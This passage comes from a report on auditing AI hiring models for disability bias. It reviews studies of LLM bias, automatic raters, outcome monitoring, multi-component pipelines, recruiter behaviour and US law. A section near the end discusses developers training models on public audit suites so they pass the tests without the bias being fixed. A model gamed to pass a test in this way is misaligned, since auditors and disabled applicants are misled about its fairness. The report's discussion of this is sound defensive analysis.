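Every aligned model favoured women, and all but two favoured Black candidates. But some penalised disabled candidates, while others favoured them. An employer therefore can't assume that its own model penalises disabled candidates by about 6%, or at all.

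The disability penalty was larger in occupations with a larger share of disabled workers. According to the fitted equation, a disabled candidate's odds of selection were 3.7% lower in the occupation with the smallest share and 9.1% lower in the one with the largest. This result is less certain than the overall average because its p-value is 0.02, it is one of many such comparisons, and the government publishes disability rates only for broad groups of occupations. The penalty did not vary clearly with an occupation's pay or size.

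Disability reduced the odds by 6.9% for candidates with some work experience and by 11.4% for those with none. The résumés described skills only under past jobs, so candidates without experience had no visible skills. Wang and colleagues see a parallel with statistical discrimination, in which employers who lack information about a person rely on beliefs about the group. The American accounting experiment by Ameri and colleagues found the opposite pattern among human employers, with a larger gap for experienced applicants. An audit suite should include both novices and experienced applicants.

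The effects of gender, race and disability were additive, with no significant interactions. The advantage for women outweighed the penalty for disability, so a disabled woman had about 5% better odds than an equally qualified non-disabled man of the same race. An auditor who compared only those two people would wrongly conclude that the models favoured disabled candidates.

#### A possible cause in the training data

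Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation in Olmo-3, the only model family in their study with fully public training data. About 5% of its alignment examples concern safety. Of these, 4.6% mention disability, compared with 5.8% for gender and 5.1% for race. The gap is wider among examples that advocate equality for the group, with 34% fewer for disability than for gender and 40% fewer than for race.

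The researchers also examined the model's internal calculations by changing one label in a prompt, for example from non-disabled to disabled, and measuring how far this pushed the model towards choosing that candidate. By the last layer, alignment had shifted the effects of being female and of being Black in the candidate's favour (by 0.267 and 0.440 respectively) and the effect of disability slightly against the candidate (by 0.083).

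This evidence fits the explanation but doesn't establish it. If examples about equality help a group, a shortage of them could explain why disabled candidates gained less than women and Black candidates. A shortage doesn't explain as easily why disabled candidates would be worse off than before alignment. The internal measurements locate the bias inside the model but don't identify its source. A direct test would be to align the same pre-trained model again with more examples about disability and see whether the penalty shrinks.

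### Why a result for race cannot stand in for disability

An employer might hope that a model with a good record on race will also treat disabled people fairly. The best evidence on how racial bias has changed over time is *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, in which Gao, Jiang and Yan tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They gave each model one application at a time, with a name typical of Black or white Americans, and asked for a yes or no on whether to offer the applicant a phone interview.

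The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, accepted white applicants 2.12 percentage points more often than Black applicants, a somewhat larger gap than the 1.6 points an earlier field experiment found among large American employers. Of the 13 later models, seven clearly favoured Black applicants, by up to 3.01 points. Two more also favoured Black applicants, but by margins that were not significant after correction for multiple testing. The other four showed no significant difference.

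OpenAI's models show the change most clearly:

| Model | Release | Gap in favour of white applicants |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 points (not significant) |

The claim of a reversal between generations depends on GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023 in the study. A model's size may matter as well as its age. The small Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap in favour of Black applicants, while the larger Llama-3.3-70B, released a few months later, had no significant gap.

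A second recent audit, *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026), gave four models 210 résumés for 14 jobs and also found little or no effect from names associated with race, ethnicity or Indian castes. When the models had to choose between two résumés, though, the order of the résumés significantly affected the choice.

Neither audit tested disability, and there is good reason not to extend their results to it. Gao, Jiang and Yan found that racial and gender gaps tended to go together, so a model's result on one was a rough guide to the other. Disability did not follow this pattern in the study by Wang and colleagues, where the same group of aligned models favoured women and Black candidates but penalised disabled ones. Most of those models would have passed if an employer had checked them only for bias against Black applicants.

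The signals also differ, so a model can treat two names alike and still respond differently to an applicant who mentions a scholarship for deaf students or asks for captions. An audit of names also doesn't test whether a model takes accommodations into account, because a name, unlike some disabilities, doesn't slow an applicant down on a timed test.

### A choice between three identical candidates

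In *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025) ran the three-profile test described earlier, in which otherwise identical candidates answer a disability question with "yes", "no" or "I do not want to answer". Five fairly small models each selected one of the three for a job. The researchers used 16 occupations, three prompt wordings and about 102,000 samples, and randomised the order of the candidates.

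A fair model would choose each candidate about a third of the time. All five models most often chose the candidate who answered no, and no occupation had a balanced result. Llama 3.2 and Mistral chose the candidate who declined to answer more often than the one who said yes, while GPT-4o-mini did the reverse. Keeping a disability private would therefore have helped an applicant with some of these models and hurt with another.

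Kamruzzaman and Kim chose occupations in which the employment rates of disabled and non-disabled people differ by less than two percentage points. The models' preference is therefore hard to explain as a reflection of who usually does those jobs.

This forced choice, like others, shows the direction of a bias much better than its practical size. The prompt told the models that the candidates were equally qualified and didn't allow a tie, so the models could choose between them only by their answers about disability. It also drew further attention to disability by including a long definition, with examples from cancer to schizophrenia.

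With 102,000 choices, a model that picked the "no" candidate 34% of the time instead of 33.3% would produce a chi-squared statistic of about 20, well above the 6.0 needed for significance. The actual statistics ranged from about 46,700 to 128,000, so the preference was large within this task. But these statistics can't be used to estimate how many disabled applicants would lose an interview at an employer that scored each application separately.

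The models' explanations suggest what they associated with their answers. Mistral wrote that a candidate without a disability "has built a career without needing accommodations" and might be more confident, but the profile supported neither claim. Other explanations rested on the assumption that disabled candidates would struggle to adapt or to do creative work. As in the GPT-4 résumé study, the explanations accompanied the choices and may not show what caused them. They can still help auditors design tests. For example, an auditor could add the sentence "I do not need any accommodations" to the disabled candidate's application and see whether the gap closes.

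Kamruzzaman and Kim also had the models choose between disabled candidates of different races. Adding the disability information changed which race some models preferred. Gemma, for example, switched from favouring Hispanic candidates to favouring white ones. This conflicts with the results of Wang and colleagues, who found no interactions, although when a model must choose between otherwise equal candidates, a very slight shift can change which one it picks.

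### What models write about disabled candidates

A model can recommend a disabled applicant and still describe them in a demeaning way. To look for such language, Phutane and colleagues asked six models in the *ABLEIST* study to write conversations between two hiring managers about a candidate for a job as a schoolteacher or software developer. Of the 47 candidate profiles, one was a baseline with no stated identity. The other 46 described candidates with blindness, autism or cerebral palsy, often combined with a gender, nationality or Indian caste. Each model wrote five conversations per profile and job, for a total of 2,820 across the six models.

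The researchers checked each conversation for eight kinds of harm. The last three in the table can apply to any marginalised group.

| Measure | What counts as harm |
|---|---|
| One-size-fits-all ableism | Assuming that everyone with a disability has the same traits or needs |
| Infantilization | Treating the candidate as less competent or independent |
| Technoableism | Presenting technology as a way to fix or overcome the disability |
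| Anticipated ableism | Raising other people's possible prejudice as a concern |
| Ability saviorism | Offering help that the candidate hasn't asked for |
| Inspiration porn | Admiring the candidate for their identity instead of their qualifications |
| Superhumanization | Crediting the candidate with extraordinary talent because of their identity |
| Tokenism | Valuing the candidate mainly as a contribution to diversity |

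At least one of these harms appeared in 99.7% of the conversations about disabled candidates, compared with 43.3% of the baseline conversations. The type of harm depended on the disability. Models often described blind candidates as competent only with a screen reader, and they credited autistic candidates with intense focus or even "bug-free code". Teachers received more harmful comments than developers, particularly praise for being an inspiration to pupils.

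Inspiration porn, superhumanization and tokenism became more common when a disabled candidate was also a woman, transgender or Dalit (a member of a historically oppressed caste). They rose by 10% to 51% on average, compared with 6% when the added identity was male or Brahmin (a historically privileged caste). The other five measures were already close to 100%, so they had almost no room to rise.

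Phutane and colleagues also ran the conversations through four widely used tools for detecting toxic language, including Google's Perspective and OpenAI's moderation system. None of the conversations reached the threshold for a warning. These tools mainly detect insults, threats and similar abuse, and the conversations were polite. An employer therefore can't treat the absence of a warning from a moderation filter as evidence that a hiring model is fair to disabled people.

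#### Interpreting the 99.7% figure

The figure is a poor estimate of how often harmful language would appear in ordinary hiring. The researchers designed the prompt to "foreground" the candidate's identities, and it gave the models little else to discuss beyond age and experience. The models also had to write a conversation between two managers, a format that lends itself to raising doubts and responding to them. A model that reads a full résumé and returns a score may never write anything similar.

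The baseline is also small, at 60 conversations. Phutane and colleagues report that harms became between 1.15 and 58 times as common when they added a disability. A harm could become 58 times as common only if it appeared in about one of the 60 baseline conversations, since it can't appear in more than 100% of conversations. One or two more baseline cases would have cut that ratio by half or more. The measures probably also count some ordinary hiring talk as harmful, because 43.3% of the baseline conversations contained at least one harm with no mention of disability.

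Some of the labels are open to dispute. One remark labeled as technoableism is that "with the right tools" disabled people can be as productive as anyone else. Out of context, this could be a condescending assumption or a practical point about accommodation. An auditor can make the two easier to distinguish by including an accommodation request in the application. If the candidate has asked for a screen reader, the response is expected to discuss how to provide one.

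A model can also write something harmful about a candidate without rejecting them. Tokenism and superhumanization may even lead a model to recommend someone, and the eight measures don't record whether it did. The language can still do damage if a recruiter reads it. An auditor should score the decision and the text separately, so that an approval for demeaning reasons doesn't count as a full pass.

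### Answers to people who mention a disability

Panda, Agarwal and Patel (2025), in *AccessEval*, covered a wider range of disabilities, although none of their six subject areas was hiring. They wrote 234 ordinary questions, such as how to plan for an emergency fund, and made nine versions of each that mentioned a type of disability. They asked 21 models all of these questions and used automatic measures to compare the answers' emotional tone, attitude towards the people described, and quality as judged by another language model.

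The judge scored the answer to the disability version at least 5% lower in 23% to 57% of pairs, depending on the model. This share was highest for speech impairments, at 48%, and among the lowest for vision impairments, at 37%. Models made some basic errors, such as recommending captions to blind people and screen readers to deaf people. Larger models made fewer factual mistakes, but their tone was no better.

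These percentages count how often an answer got worse but not how often it got better. If an unbiased model's answers to two versions of a question varied at random, the second would still score lower about half the time. The results for tone and attitude, mostly between 50% and 60%, are not far above that level. The judge's average scores are better evidence of bias. For all 21 models, they were significantly lower for the disability versions.

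Even a real drop in quality may not be bias, since prompts that mention a disability are often harder to answer. A good answer about remote work for deaf professionals has to cover everything in the general answer and also the relevant accessibility features. For an employer, though, the reason for a mistake may matter less than its effect on applicants. If a chatbot that handles applicants' requests offers a deaf person a screen reader, the applicant still has no captions. An auditor can test for such mistakes by writing requests for different accommodations and checking whether the chatbot offers the right one each time.

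### How far automatic raters agree with disabled people

Both studies used a language model to label most of the text. This makes large audits affordable, but they are useful only if the model detects the problems that disabled people would notice.

Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024), in *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, tested this with 200 social media comments, 175 of them ableist. They had 130 disabled people, 60 non-disabled people and several automatic systems rate the comments for toxicity and ableism. The toxicity filters among those systems rated only toxicity. The table gives average ratings on a scale of about 1 to 10.

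| Rater | Toxicity of ableist comments | Ableism of ableist comments | Ableism of other comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 7.07 | 7.15 | 2.23 |
| Non-disabled people | 6.01 | 6.19 | 2.25 |
| Perspective (toxicity filter) | 3.34 | – | – |
| GPT-4 | 6.28 | 7.73 | 2.61 |
| Gemini | 5.32 | 5.49 | 1.78 |
| Claude | 6.50 | 8.23 | 3.62 |
| Llama | 6.91 | 7.34 | 3.21 |

The language models' average ratings were much closer to disabled people's than the filter's were, but the models often disagreed with disabled people about which comments were worst. The correlation with disabled people's toxicity ratings was only 0.36 for GPT-4 and 0.51 for Gemini, out of a maximum of 1. Adding points to every rating could correct Gemini's low average, but it would not fix the order of GPT-4's ratings. Some of the mismatch is probably noise, because only six or seven disabled people rated each comment.

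The models were most likely to underrate the toxicity of comments meant kindly. Disabled people gave 9.67 to a comment calling autism a gift that makes people smart, while GPT-4 gave it 3.80. The models also overrated some comments. Claude gave an ableism rating of 6.6 to a comment explaining why a word for people with dwarfism is a slur, while disabled people gave it 1.33. Hiring text is likely to contain both kinds of sentence, such as praise for a candidate's courage or a line about campaigning against discrimination.

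A more recent study is more favourable to automatic raters. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (Smith, Chilton and Bragg, 2026), disabled people and GPT-4o each marked ableist phrases in short stories, explained the problem and suggested a correction. More than 100 other disabled people then judged both sets of notes without knowing that one came from humans. They agreed with each set about 72% of the time, and 43.9% preferred GPT-4o's notes overall, compared with 23.4% who preferred the human notes.

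The two results are compatible because accepting a reasonable explanation is easier than independently giving a sentence the same score. Participants liked GPT-4o's notes partly for their clear and consistent style. The human notes combined many people's comments, which the researchers condensed with GPT-4o's help and then edited. The preference is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4o is better at finding ableism.

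Smith and colleagues also found that the original disabled annotators often disagreed with one another, so a model can't match everyone's judgement. Their agreement, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.18 for the story about reduced mobility to 0.40 for the one about intellectual and learning disabilities.

An automatic rater's high agreement with human labels is useful only if the auditor knows who the humans were. In *AccessEval*, the judge model's scores correlated at 0.84 with those of three human annotators, but Panda and colleagues don't say whether any of them was disabled. In *ABLEIST*, three of the researchers first labelled conversations by hand, and their agreement rose from 0.37 in the first round to 0.71 only after they discussed their differences twice. The model they then chose as a labeller matched their final labels well on most measures, but it learned one team's interpretation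 of the definitions. An auditor who uses an automatic rater should have disabled people label a random sample independently, and should report the agreement for each type of harm.

### Conflicting results and missing tests

The hiring studies agree that models are biased against disabled candidates on average, but it is unclear which disabilities fare worst. With GPT-4, the autism CV fared worst and the blindness CV comparatively well. Panda and colleagues found that the quality of answers fell most often for speech impairments, while their tone worsened most often for hearing impairments. These studies used different measures and prompts, so one study's results for a disability may not hold in another. An auditor therefore has no basis for testing only the disability that fared worst in an earlier study and assuming that the rest are safe.

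There is very little evidence on how models treat particular disabilities in hiring decisions. The two largest studies didn't specify the disability. They used either "reports a disability" or a yes on a form, so they can't show whether a model accepts wheelchair users but rejects people with schizophrenia. The GPT-4 study named five conditions but used a single CV. *ABLEIST* named three but measured language rather than decisions. None of these studies tested decisions about applicants with a stammer, epilepsy, diabetes, an intellectual disability or bipolar disorder, or about people with more than one named disability. They also left out conditions that come and go, and applicants who ask for an accommodation.

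The disability studies also tested no models newer than 2025. Gao, Jiang and Yan included several models released in 2026, and Ul Haq and colleagues tested two from the GPT-6 family, but those audits covered race, gender, ethnicity or origin. OpenAI's models went from favouring white applicants to favouring Black ones in little more than a year, so the 2025 results on disability are weak evidence about a model that an employer installs now. The employer would have to run the disability tests on that model and repeat them when the vendor replaces it.

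## What a passing result leaves untested

Suppose an employer runs a well-made suite on its current model, using metrics that can catch a uniform penalty, and finds no significant gap. This supports only the conclusion that, when the auditor added these disability signals to these applications, this version of the model did not lower its scores by more than the audit could detect. It does not prove that the employer treats disabled applicants fairly, which is a much broader claim about real applicants, the rest of the software and the recruiters who make the final decisions.

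A failing result has limits too. Tan and colleagues write that the gaps in their audit measure how vulnerable models are to conspicuous cues, not how much discrimination occurs in real hiring. Chen and Xiao describe their results similarly. An employer can answer the broader questions with other kinds of evidence, but all of them cost money and several require disabled people to give up some privacy.

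### Disabilities missing from the suite

A suite can't detect a penalty for a disability that nobody thought to include. Suppose automated interview software ends an answer after three seconds of silence. This would cut off some applicants who stammer, and some who type their answers into a device that speaks for them. If the suite contains neither group, the software can still pass.

Live sessions with disabled users can reveal such problems, and the auditor can turn each obstacle into a new test case.

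*When Disability Disclosure Travels* (Taheri, Tazike and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 disabled adults about what they tell AI assistants. Eight of them reported more than one type of disability, so even a small group can include combinations that a test suite covering only single disabilities leaves out. The interviews lasted 44 to 86 minutes, and the researchers paid each person $20 and offered captions, breaks, split sessions and the option of answering in writing. Asking participants to work through a full job application would take longer and should pay more.

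A dozen volunteers can show that an obstacle exists, but not how many applicants it stops. Volunteers may also be unusually good with technology, as most of the people in these interviews were, and get past obstacles that would stop others. Recordings of the sessions need the same protection as recorded interviews, and the auditor should agree in advance on when to delete them.

### Applicants whose records reflect earlier exclusion

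In a matched pair, the disabled applicant has the same degree, certificate and six years of experience as the base applicant. A real deaf accountant might have only three years, because earlier employers turned her down or wouldn't pay for an interpreter. Suppose the model gives 74 to an applicant with six years of experience and 68 to one with three, and the cutoff is 70. The model passes the test because both applications in the pair score 74, but the deaf accountant scores 68 and misses the shortlist.

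Real résumés may differ from synthetic ones in style and wording. For this reason, *Bias in the Tails* (2026), an audit that used synthetic résumés, describes its results as a likely lower bound on real bias. A disability test suite could also understate bias, but it could instead overstate the harm, because many disabled applicants leave out the signals of disability that the suite adds.

Outcome monitoring can show what happens to real applicants. The employer invites them to say whether they are disabled, then compares selection rates for those who answer. It should do this separately for each job, because pooled results can look perfect when individual jobs have large gaps. In this invented example, equal numbers of disabled people apply for each type of job, and so do equal numbers of other people:

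| | Disabled applicants recommended | Other applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse jobs | 65% | 50% | 1.30 |
| Finance jobs | 35% | 50% | 0.70 |
| Both together | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |

Sarah Bana, one of the researchers who studied pymetrics, described a pattern like this to Dunham and said it was roughly what her team had found for race (Dunham, 2026, *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*).

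#### What the pymetrics data showed

Pymetrics' models had passed earlier checks. The company's researchers had pooled applications from all jobs and found no differences large enough to prompt scrutiny under US standards. In a study the company funded, outside researchers had confirmed that seven models were trained with constraints against such differences.

Bommasani and colleagues then analysed each position separately. About 26% of applications from Black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants went to positions that failed the US impact-ratio test for their group. The models for those positions would have recommended about 41,000 more applications if they had recommended these applicants at the same rate as the most-selected group.

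The researchers also followed people who applied for several jobs, which an audit of one employer can't do. Among those who applied for four positions, the models rejected 10% from all four. If the decisions were independent, each with the average rejection rate of about 42%, that share would be about 3% (0.42⁴). A more careful comparison, using each position's actual rejection rate, also found more repeated rejection than chance would produce. In a simulation, applicants had to apply for 25 positions to have a 99.9% chance of at least one recommendation, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

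Nobody has published a similar analysis for disability. If a vendor's models all penalise slow play, though, a person with a hand tremor could face the same penalty at one employer after another. Each employer might see only one such applicant and not notice the pattern.

Monitoring also can't isolate the cause of a bias, as a test suite can. According to Stanford University (2026), the researchers don't yet know why the tools are biased. An auditor could look for the cause by changing one part of an applicant's record at a time.

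#### Too few answers, and the risks of asking

Only 40% of the applicants in the pymetrics data reported their race. Bommasani and colleagues left out any position with fewer than 30 applicants who reported belonging to the group in question, so their analysis for Black applicants covered 772 of the 1,746 positions.

There would be much less data on disability. The average position in the study received about 2,400 applications. If 10% of applicants are disabled and half of them say so, the employer can identify 120 disabled applicants. If one in 20 of these is blind, there are six blind applicants, too few to calculate a useful selection rate. Monitoring is therefore better for checking disabled applicants as a whole in each common job, while a test suite is better for comparing particular disabilities.

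Those who answer may not be typical either, because people who expect discrimination have the most reason not to answer. The employer should store the answers where the hiring model can't read them, since all the models in *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias* favored candidates who said they had no disability. It should also avoid reporting results for very small groups. If a report shows that six blind people applied and none got an interview, anyone who knows one of them learns that person's result.

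There is a dispute over whether US employers may ask about disability. OFCCP considers the question illegal, but DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, tells federal contractors they can still ask voluntarily if they follow the ADA. Companies may also become less willing to share their data with researchers. Bommasani and colleagues fear their own findings could have this effect.

### Requirements that have nothing to do with the job

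Suppose an employer requires a driving licence for an accounting job that involves no driving, and its model rejects everyone without one. The applicants in a matched pair either both have a licence or both lack one, so the model treats them the same and passes the test, even though the requirement excludes every blind accountant.

The study of résumé screening by Castleman and colleagues wouldn't detect this problem, because it takes the qualifications in the job advertisement as given and would credit a model for preferring the applicant with the licence. It tests whether language models have the more basic ability to recognise the better-qualified candidate, using pairs of résumés in which one has one, two or three more qualifications than the other. The ranges in the table come from two sets of résumés, one written by Claude and one by Gemini.

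| Model | Correct choices, one qualification apart | Correct choices, three qualifications apart |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 86–97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% |

When the candidates were one qualification apart, Llama 3.3 picked the stronger one no more often than the 50% expected from random choice, mostly because it declined to choose. Declining does less harm than picking the weaker candidate if a person then reviews the case, but many hiring systems don't allow a model to decline.

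Small differences in qualifications matter because many applicants for a competitive job are probably almost equally qualified. A model that can't tell them apart may treat disabled and non-disabled people equally while turning down good candidates from both groups. Castleman and colleagues therefore argue for measuring validity and fairness separately. Models newer than those tested probably make fewer mistakes, since the larger and more recent models in the study generally did better.

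#### Checking the score against the work

An employer can check whether a requirement or score is relevant by comparing it with how well people do the job, but employers have performance records only for people they hired. If everyone hired scored at least 70, the records can't show how someone who scored 60 would have done. Employers could find out by hiring some lower-scoring applicants as an experiment, but few would want to.

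Disabled employees will also be scarce in the data. A firm that hires 40 accountants might have two or three who are disabled, and linking their disabilities to their performance would expose very sensitive information. Their performance ratings could be misleading, because a supervisor may be prejudiced or the firm may not have provided a suitable screen reader. A sample of real work, such as reconciling a set of accounts with the right accommodation, is cheaper and easier to mark without knowing who did it.

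Some studies judge a screening method by how the candidates it selects do at a later stage of hiring. *Better Together* (2025) reports that finalists chosen with the help of AI interviews passed the final interview about 20 percentage points more often than those chosen from résumés. That is useful evidence that the two methods select different people, but it doesn't show how well those people would do the job. If the interviewers are biased against people who stammer, a model with the same bias will seem to predict success.

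### Software that differs from the tested model

Auditors often test a model on its own, but in real hiring it may be one of several components from different companies. Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, argue that components can each seem unbiased and still discriminate when combined. Their example is a résumé parser, which turns a document into data fields, followed by a ranking algorithm and a cutoff the employer sets.

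Suppose the parser discards the volunteering section of every résumé. A disabled accountant gained two years of bookkeeping experience as a volunteer when she couldn't find paid work. The ranking algorithm scores such experience fairly and would give her a score of 73, but without that section it gives her 67. The cutoff is 70, so she loses her place. An auditor who sends complete data straight to the ranking algorithm will see the score of 73. With a cutoff of 65, the omission would not have harmed her.

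Sharma and Molamohammadi add that even after someone discovers the discrimination, the companies involved may be unable to trace its source, because each sees only its own part of the system. The company legally required to fix the problem may also lack access to the component that needs changing. Their arguments come from published research and legal texts, not from tests of a working system, so they don't establish how often combined components discriminate.

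The wording of a job advertisement can change the results even if no component changes. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), inclusive language gave non-white candidates an advantage, while language about cultural fit put them at a disadvantage. An auditor who uses one neutral advertisement could miss both effects, as well as any effect that phrases such as "high-energy environment" have on the results for disabled applicants.

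The remedy is to send the test applications through the whole system, starting with the form applicants fill in, and record what each component passes to the next. Sharma and Molamohammadi recommend repeating audits at least quarterly and after any update, and logging the software version, settings and cutoff used for each decision. The main obstacle is access. Vendors treat their algorithms as trade secrets, so the employer should negotiate access before signing a contract. The logs create a privacy risk if they also store real applicants' accommodation requests.

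### Recruiters who follow or override the score

Fair scores can still lead to unfair decisions. In *Does fair ranking lead to fair recruitment outcomes?*, Fabris, Rus and colleagues (2025) found that giving European and non-European candidates equally visible places in a ranking did not necessarily produce balanced shortlists. The result also depended on the task and on how candidates appeared on screen.

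An employer also cannot count on recruiters to correct a biased model. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose three of five candidates for interview. Participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates when they had no AI recommendations or neutral ones. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants also favoured that group in up to 90% of cases.

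Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, did better. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, compared women's chances of selection with men's across 58,765 vacancies. Women's chances were 0.70 times men's in the AI system's top recommendations, 0.81 times when recruiters ignored the recommendations and contacted other candidates, and 0.85 times when recruiters looked at the recommendations and then searched for more people. The recruiters chose when to use the recommendations, so differences between the vacancies could explain part of the improvement.

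The two tasks were also quite different. Wilson and colleagues showed participants a short list with clear signs of race, whereas Jobindex hid names and gender and let recruiters search a large database. Neither study covered disability, which would be harder to monitor than gender because first names don't reveal it. Kaya and Bogers could infer most people's gender from their first names after Jobindex stopped asking for it.

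An auditor can test this stage by giving recruiters matched applications with the model's scores attached and checking whether they override the score more often for the disabled applicant. The test takes recruiters' time, and they may behave differently if they know about it.

#### What appeals can add

Appeals can reveal mistakes by both the software and the recruiters. Suppose an employer rejects 1,000 people, 40 appeal and 12 succeed. The employer has accepted that at least 12 rejections were wrong, but it can't conclude that 30% of all rejections were, because the people who appealed probably had stronger cases than the rest. A lack of appeals is also only weak evidence of fairness. Sharma and Molamohammadi point out that even applicants who know that software screened them rarely learn which factors it used.

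An appeal may also force someone to disclose a disability to the company that has just rejected them. The people Taheri and colleagues interviewed usually told AI assistants what they needed instead of naming a diagnosis, and an appeal form could let applicants do the same. An applicant could write "The captions stopped halfway through the interview," which is enough information for the employer to investigate. Someone who didn't make the original decision should review the appeal, which adds to the cost.

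### Developers who train on the suite

Once a suite is public, a developer can train a model to pass it. A model can also be trained on the suite by accident if the test applications end up in training text collected from the web. The model may then learn to treat "Association of Blind Accountants" as harmless because that phrase is in the suite, yet still penalise an applicant who mentions a guide dog.

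A hidden test set can help reveal whether a developer has trained on the public one. Suppose the average penalty is 0.2 points on the public applications and 4 points on hidden applications of the same kind. If older models had similar penalties on both sets, the developer has probably trained on the public set, deliberately or not.

Castleman and colleagues avoid reusing old material by generating new résumés from current job advertisements. A disability audit also needs new disability signals, because a model could still recognise the same awards and memberships. Disabled reviewers have to check the new signals, which makes each update of the test suite expensive.

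Renewing the test set also makes results harder to compare over time. If a model's penalty rises from 1 point to 3, the model may have become worse or the new applications may contain stronger signals. Running the old model on the new set distinguishes between these explanations, if the vendor still offers it.

Secrecy also prevents disabled people and outside researchers from criticising the applications. One compromise is to publish each set when a new one replaces it, and let a few independent reviewers inspect the current set in confidence. The current set can still leak, because the auditor has to send the applications to the model. If the vendor runs the model on its own servers, it could keep copies, so the contract should forbid the vendor to store the applications or train on them.

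## What the law asks for and how to report an audit

Discrimination law treats disability differently from race or sex, and an auditor can answer only some of the legal questions with a test suite. The main American law on disability discrimination is the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), whose employment rules apply to employers with at least 15 workers.

### What the ADA requires

Two of the ADA's rules are especially important for hiring software. First, an employer may not use a test or other criterion that screens out disabled people, or tends to, unless it can show that the criterion is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Second, if an applicant has impaired sight, speech or hand control, a test's result must still reflect the skill the test is meant to measure. A drag-and-drop bookkeeping exercise breaks this rule if it mostly measures how well someone can use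 a mouse.

Second, an employer must provide reasonable accommodation for a qualified applicant's known limitations, unless doing so would cause undue hardship, meaning significant difficulty or expense. The duty covers the application process as well as the job. It also limits the defence under the first rule, because even a job-related criterion is unlawful if a reasonable accommodation would have let the applicant meet it.

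Third, before making a job offer, an employer may not ask whether an applicant has a disability or require a medical examination, but it may ask whether the applicant can do particular tasks. The Emotify complaint relies partly on this rule.

| Legal question | What a suite can contribute | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Does a criterion screen out disabled applicants? | Matched pairs, altered timings, live sessions | Whether it screened out a particular real person |
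| Is the criterion job-related? | Very little | How well scores match performance at work |
| Does the employer accommodate applicants? | Test requests sent through the system | What staff do with real requests |
| Does the system ask about disability too early? | A record of every question it asks | Whether a borderline question or game counts as an inquiry |

#### Why one person can have a claim

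The first rule protects "an individual with a disability" as well as a class of people. Suppose a blind accountant can't finish the drag-and-drop exercise and the employer rejects her. She may be the only blind person who applied, which would leave no selection rate to calculate. She can still bring a claim by showing that she was qualified and that the exercise screened her out because of her disability. The employer then has to justify the exercise.

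She would still have a claim even if the group figures were good. In Trewin's hiring example, each of the five rejected assistive-technology users might have a claim, although the selection rate for disabled applicants as a whole looked acceptable.

A suite can support such a claim if volunteers with screen readers get stuck at the same point. It can't replace evidence about what happened to her, such as the software version she used and whether she asked for help.

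### The four-fifths rule and New York City's audits

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978. Under the rule, federal agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. The guidelines apply to race, sex and ethnic groups, and the EEOC confirms in its interpretive guidance on the ADA that they do not apply to disability.

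An auditor can still use 0.80 as a warning level, but it is unreliable for small groups. Suppose a fair system selects half of all applicants, and six of them are blind. The ratio falls below 0.80 if the system selects two or fewer of the six, which happens by chance about 34% of the time (22/64).

According to the National Law Review, the EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive parts of the guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Rescission would not change the ADA.

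New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools within the year before their use. The audit compares selection or scoring rates by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of these. It does not cover disability, so passing it does not show how a tool treats disabled applicants.

### The federal opinion of June 2026

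A practice has a disparate impact when it looks neutral but disproportionately harms a protected group. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel published *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, an opinion rejecting the EEOC's approach to disparate impact. Title VII is the federal law against job discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex and national origin.

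The office argues that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal results alone, which pressures employers to make decisions based on race. It would limit Title VII claims in three ways:

- An employer would only have to show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and tests would be presumed job-related.
- The applicant would have to prove that the specific practice caused the disparity.
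- The applicant would also have to identify an alternative that works equally well and causes less disparity.

The opinion does not mention disability or the ADA. It also leaves out age discrimination because age is not a "suspect class", a category such as race for which courts apply the strictest constitutional review. The Supreme Court held in 1985 that intellectual disability isn't one either, so by the same reasoning the opinion would not apply to disability claims. The ADA also already requires employers to treat some disabled applicants differently by accommodating them, so the argument that a law pushes employers away from identical treatment is much weaker for disability.

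The opinion could still affect disability cases indirectly. Title VII and the ADA both use the phrase "consistent with business necessity", and an employer might ask a court to read it as loosely under the ADA as the opinion does under Title VII. That argument would be weak because the office chose its reading to avoid a constitutional problem about race, and the opinion does not bind courts.

Enforcement is a more immediate concern. The National Law Review reports that the EEOC has stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, and that on June 4 it issued a plan prioritizing intentional discrimination. It is unclear whether the change covers ADA claims. The agency has also deleted its guidance on assessing hiring algorithms under Title VII and the ADA, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Disabled applicants can still sue employers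 themselves, but they may get less help from the government.

Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the opinion has made some employers unsure whether to keep testing for unintentional bias. But the opinion gives them little reason to stop testing for disability bias. Matched pairs use invented applicants, so an employer can run them without choosing any real person because of a disability.

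### State and European rules

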